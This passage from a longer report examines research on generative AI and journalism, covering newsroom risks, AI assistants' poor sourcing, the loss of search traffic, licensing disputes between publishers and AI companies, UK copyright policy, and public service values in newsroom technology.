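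The two methods could be combined. Rinehart welcomed an outside view of how the AP team worked, and Jones's workshops would benefit from one too. An outside researcher could interview the participants six months after a session, without the organisers present, and ask which decisions about AI they had taken part in since. The BBC's records could then show whether their involvement had changed any of those decisions.

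## Generative AI and the future of news

Jones's BBC fieldwork was mostly about the tools journalists use. Since 2023 she has also studied how generative AI affects the supply of news as a whole. AI companies train their models on news articles, and some people now get their news from a chatbot without visiting a publisher's website. Newsrooms can lose readers and income this way, even if they understand their own software well.

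### The 2023 risk review

*Generative AI & Journalism* (Jones, Jones and Luger, 2023), PubVIA's short review for newsrooms, described nineteen risks, which it divided into editorial, legal and societal. It was published about six months after the release of ChatGPT and drew on published research, press reports, workshops with BBC staff, and interviews and focus groups with BBC journalists.

An editorial risk is a breach of professional standards. For example, the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tried using GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to write the fact boxes that accompany stories. The boxes contained invented numbers and wrongly connected facts, and sub-editing them took longer than sub-editing boxes written by hand.

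The legal risks include libel, copyright infringement and the loss of confidential data. A reporter who pastes an unpublished document into a chatbot may give the company behind it the right to reuse the text, while the terms of service leave the reporter liable for the chatbot's output. Workers at Samsung had already leaked source code and meeting notes by typing them into ChatGPT.

Societal risks build up slowly and have many causes. They include the failure of news businesses, large amounts of false information, the loss of entry-level jobs and the concentration of power in a few technology companies. People can be harmed by these risks without using an AI tool.

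The categories overlap. The technology site CNET had to correct many errors in articles written with AI, and some of the articles closely resembled other publishers' work. The errors were an editorial failure, and the similarities could have led to a legal claim. If enough outlets did the same, readers might trust all news less.

The review works well as a checklist, but it doesn't rank the risks or estimate how likely they are, so an editor could not use it to decide which to deal with first. Most of its examples are press reports of single incidents, which show that a failure can happen but not how often.

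### Missing sources

For most of the risks, the review gives a cause, likely consequences and examples. Its discussion of missing sources matters to both reporters and readers, and can be partly checked against later research.

Journalists justify a claim by being able to say where they got it. In 2023, most generative AI tools could not or did not show where their information came from, because developers had built them to produce text that was persuasive rather than traceable. ChatGPT also made up references, sometimes attaching a real person's name to work that did not exist. OpenAI could change the model at any time, so a reporter might not get the same answer twice.

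A reporter who relied on such an answer would have to check everything in it beyond common knowledge, often without a source to start from. Sub-editors would also have a harder job, because they depend on reporters to assess their sources and are used to catching human mistakes. ChatGPT once gave a researcher a reference to a Guardian article that never existed. The journalist named as the article's author found the reference plausible enough to search the newspaper's archive for it.

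Some of the review's technical claims are out of date. AI assistants now commonly search the web and attach links to their answers. According to the review, language models could not reason about what is true and only manipulated the form of language. This no longer describes models that work through a problem in steps and check their answers against documents. The claim that AI-written text tends to be bland applied to the default style of early models, which was never a fixed limit.

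The concern about sources has remained more relevant, though the problem has changed. In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters, studied how AI assistants answered questions about the news. According to the Association for International Broadcasting's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, Google's Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its responses, more than double the rate of the other assistants. This was largely because of poor sourcing. Error rates had fallen somewhat since an earlier BBC test but were still high.

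A linked page may not support the sentence that cites it, and many readers won't find out. In research by the Reuters Institute, only a third of users said they consistently clicked through to the sources of AI-generated search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never did.

The 2025 study is a fair test of AI assistants at the time, but companies have since released newer models, so its percentages may no longer be accurate. The BBC and the EBU's other members compete with AI assistants for audiences and had an interest in the result, although that does not mean they graded the answers unfairly. The EBU has published a toolkit based on the research that categorizes the errors and describes a good answer to a news question. Others could use it to repeat the test. In the toolkit, the EBU also asks the public to learn what can go wrong with these answers, which extends Jones's concern with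 AI literacy from journalists to their audience.

### From newsroom errors to the news business

The review warned in June 2023 that search engines might stop sending readers to news websites if they began answering questions directly. Google launched AI Overviews, summaries that appear above the search results, in May 2024. Over the next year, more searches ended without a click and search traffic to news publishers fell, according to US data from the analytics company Similarweb cited by the Reuters Institute. The timing fits the warning, though other changes may have contributed to the fall.

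In 2025, still only 7% of online news consumers and 15% of those under 25 used AI assistants for news, according to figures quoted by AIB. Publishers therefore have more to fear for now from AI summaries in ordinary search, which people see whether or not they have chosen to use AI.

Jones studied these wider effects as a policy fellow at DCMS, working with Vassilis Galanos, a lecturer in digital work at the University of Stirling. For *Generative AI & Journalism: Mapping the Risk Landscape*, Galanos and Jones (2024) interviewed and surveyed a range of experts. They considered the risks to journalism as an industry, an institution, a practice and a product. They also considered the "information commons", the shared stock of information that journalism helps to supply, and the people who depend on it.

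Their main finding was that generative AI makes existing problems worse. News organisations had been losing income for years before ChatGPT, and false information and falling trust were already problems. The experts strongly favoured intervention. They suggested requiring more transparency from AI companies, teaching journalists and the public new skills, developing new standards, and strengthening public policy and funding.

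If AI mainly amplifies older problems, rules about AI can remove only part of the harm. A local newspaper that was failing before 2022 may still fail even if it is paid fairly for its articles. Public funding would address the older problem more directly, but it costs the government more than a transparency rule does.

Experts' opinions are useful for identifying risks, especially early on, but they do not measure harm. To show that AI had amplified a particular problem, researchers would need evidence such as data on traffic, income or trust over time, compared with the trend before generative AI.

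The report reached ministers. In July 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked how the government had assessed the risks of AI to independent media. Baroness Twycross, replying for the government in *Media: Artificial Intelligence* (2025), named the report and said the government had helped to fund BRAID, the programme that produced it. She also mentioned ministers' meetings with publishers and broadcasters. She did not say which of the report's findings the government accepted or what it would do about them, so her answer does not show that the report influenced policy.

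### News as material for AI

The 2023 review treated copyright mainly as a risk to newsrooms that used AI, since they might publish text or images that infringed someone else's rights. By late 2024, the more pressing question was what AI companies owed newsrooms for using their work.

BRAID and the Ada Lovelace Institute held a workshop on generative AI and news in November 2024 with major news publishers, AI specialists, lawyers and copyright experts. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The workshop's report, *Journalism and generative AI* (2025), is about the use of news for both training and "grounding". In training, a model learns patterns from a large collection of text, while in grounding, the system retrieves articles when a user asks a question and bases its answer on them.

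The difference affects a publisher's bargaining position. A company that has already trained a model on a newspaper's archive has little reason to pay for it unless a court orders it to. But to answer questions about this morning's news, the company needs access to this morning's articles, which the publisher can try to withhold.

Some publishers had sued AI companies by then, and others had sold them licences. The participants discussed what safeguards could help sustain a supply of public interest news from many independent providers. Individual deals would not obviously achieve that. According to the Reuters Institute, publishers with deals include the Associated Press, Axel Springer in Germany and Le Monde in France. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, told the institute that OpenAI seemed to be signing one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Smaller outlets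 would then lose the same traffic without receiving the income.

Publishers have since begun to negotiate together. The BBC, the Financial Times and the Guardian helped found Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR), a coalition developing shared technical standards and a licensing framework. Its members can still make their own deals. The BBC's role in SPUR is close to the one Jones and her co-authors wanted for it, although they had other public broadcasters in mind as partners.

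Danish publishers have gone further by negotiating through one organisation, which represents almost the whole national news industry, including the public service broadcaster. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI did not dispute having trained its models on Danish news but would not pay for it. The organisation announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026. No Danish outlet had signed a deal with OpenAI when the institute's article appeared. Acting together had therefore prevented the company from picking one favoured publisher, but it had not yet brought in any money from OpenAI.

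### UK copyright policy

Training a model usually involves copying works, and copyright owners can normally decide who copies theirs. When the workshop took place, the UK government was considering a wider copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. It opened a consultation the following month, and its preferred option would have let AI developers copy works for training unless the owner had opted out.

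Nine BRAID researchers, not including Jones, wrote *BRAID Researchers' Response to the UK AI & Copyright Consultation* (Bryan-Kinns, Bunz, Collett and colleagues, 2025) in a personal capacity. Six opposed the government's preferred option, arguing that it put the burden on creators, many of whom would not know that they had to opt out or how.

They also objected that opting out might not work. Websites commonly opt out with a file that lists which pages automated programs may visit. A newspaper can add this file to its own site but not to every site that has copied its articles. An opt-out also comes too late for a model already trained on the work. Clementine Collett instead proposed an opt-in system, under which developers would need permission first.

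Mercedes Bunz, who was not one of the six, saw some promise in a separate "do not train" file, which would let a search engine list a page while telling AI developers not to train on it. This would suit news publishers, who need people to find their articles, but only if AI companies respected the file.

The government received 11,520 responses, and most rejected its proposal. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), it said that it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out. It decided not to intervene in the licensing market for now and promised to develop best practice on transparency about training data. It said it would not change copyright law until it was confident that the reforms would meet its objectives.

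A British law would have limited reach. The government expects most training to take place in countries with the most permissive rules. Transparency could still help British publishers, since they cannot easily sue or negotiate over copying they don't know about.

Progress since March has been slow. In the petition *Protect creators' rights*, Edward Phelan asked for a law requiring AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. The government replied in August 2026 that it would look at best practice as part of a review of creators' control over their work. In October Dame Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons committee for culture and media, wrote to the minister in *AI and copyright* (2026) that it was unclear which minister or department was in charge of the subject, and asked when the review would appear.

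The news industry wants quicker action. News chief executives and editors called on the Prime Minister to back an AI transparency bill (Tobitt, 2026, *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*). In November the News Media Association, the publishers' group, asked the government to support the competition regulator in dealing with Meta's new terms for AI scraping, the automated copying of web pages (Brooker, 2026, *Meta 'holding publishers over a barrel', says News Media Association chief*). Competition law offers another way to address an imbalance of power that copyright law has not yet corrected.

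Public broadcasters have a further problem with withholding their work. Paula Westenberger, one of the BRAID respondents, quoted the argument that publicly funded museums and archives may serve their purpose better by supplying AI systems with trustworthy information than by blocking them. The same could be true of a broadcaster with a duty to inform everyone. AI assistants will still answer questions about the news without its reporting, perhaps from worse sources, but supplying the reporting freely helps companies that may draw away its audience.

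### The benefits of AI for journalism

AI also lets journalists do work that was previously too expensive, such as searching large collections of documents, translating stories and making news accessible to more people. Alexandra Borchardt, writing for the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), argued that AI could make journalism more local, more inclusive and better suited to people's different needs. She concluded that its greatest risks were to journalism's business models rather than to journalism itself.

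Galanos and Jones describe a broader set of risks, including those to journalism as a practice and an institution. The disagreement partly depends on how far journalism can be separated from the business that pays for it. In a commercial newsroom, a collapse in advertising soon leads to fewer reporters. A publicly funded broadcaster is better protected from lost clicks, but it may struggle to defend its funding if people no longer know that the news they read in a chatbot came from its journalists.

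The House of Lords inquiry *The future of news* concluded that efficiencies from AI were unlikely on their own to transform news or its finances. Some experts thought AI would help public broadcasters serve audiences with increasingly different needs, while others worried about too much personalisation. In the Reuters Institute's 2024 survey, 56% of UK journalists used AI at work at least once a week and 62% saw it as a threat, according to the University of Oxford's *Most UK journalists perceive AI as a threat, new RISJ research reveals*.

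Jones does not deny AI's benefits. The 2023 review deliberately left them out and directed readers to other guides. It warned that blanket mistrust could hinder helpful uses of AI and that over-reliance could lead to harmful ones. It also accepted that AI might have "democratising effects" under the right conditions, and said that its effect on jobs would depend on how managers introduced it and what they prioritised.

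Jones distinguishes between kinds of task. In the abstract for a talk, Design Informatics' *BRAID x IDI Hybrid Seminar*, she treats transcription and data processing as commonplace. She is more concerned that newsrooms using generative AI are "delegating core processes of communication and meaning making to machines". Translation is difficult to place because it seems routine but can require editorial decisions. For example, a word for an armed group may be neutral in one language and partisan in another.

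### Technology that fits public service values

Jones proposes that public service media develop and use what her Design Informatics profile calls "value-aligned" technologies. She means technologies that are consistent with public service values, a narrower sense than AI researchers' frequent use of "alignment" to mean getting a system to act as people intend. The 2023 review lists these values as impartiality, fairness, balance, diversity and universality, which is the aim of serving everyone. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, RIC similarly works to make technology support public media's values and goals.

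By this definition, a model could follow every instruction correctly and still be wrong for the BBC. A summary tool might be accurate in each story but regularly leave out the smaller parties' positions to save space, and the BBC would then be failing to give balanced coverage. Someone would have to compare many summaries to notice.

The review explains why this is hard to prevent. A professional standard, such as checking a quotation, can be written down as a rule, but values are more general, and journalists work out what those values require through experience and discussion. News organisations also have little say over the models they use. The review calls the possible result "value misalignment".

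Public service values can also conflict. Universality is a good reason for a broadcaster to translate its news into as many languages as possible. But as Jones and colleagues pointed out, language models work better in some languages than in others. A small newsroom may have nobody who can check the weaker translations, so the audiences with the least news in their own language could get the least reliable version of it. A broadcaster could offer fewer languages and pay people to check them, or offer more and label them as unchecked. Public service values support both choices, so calling a system "value-aligned" does not settle which one to make.
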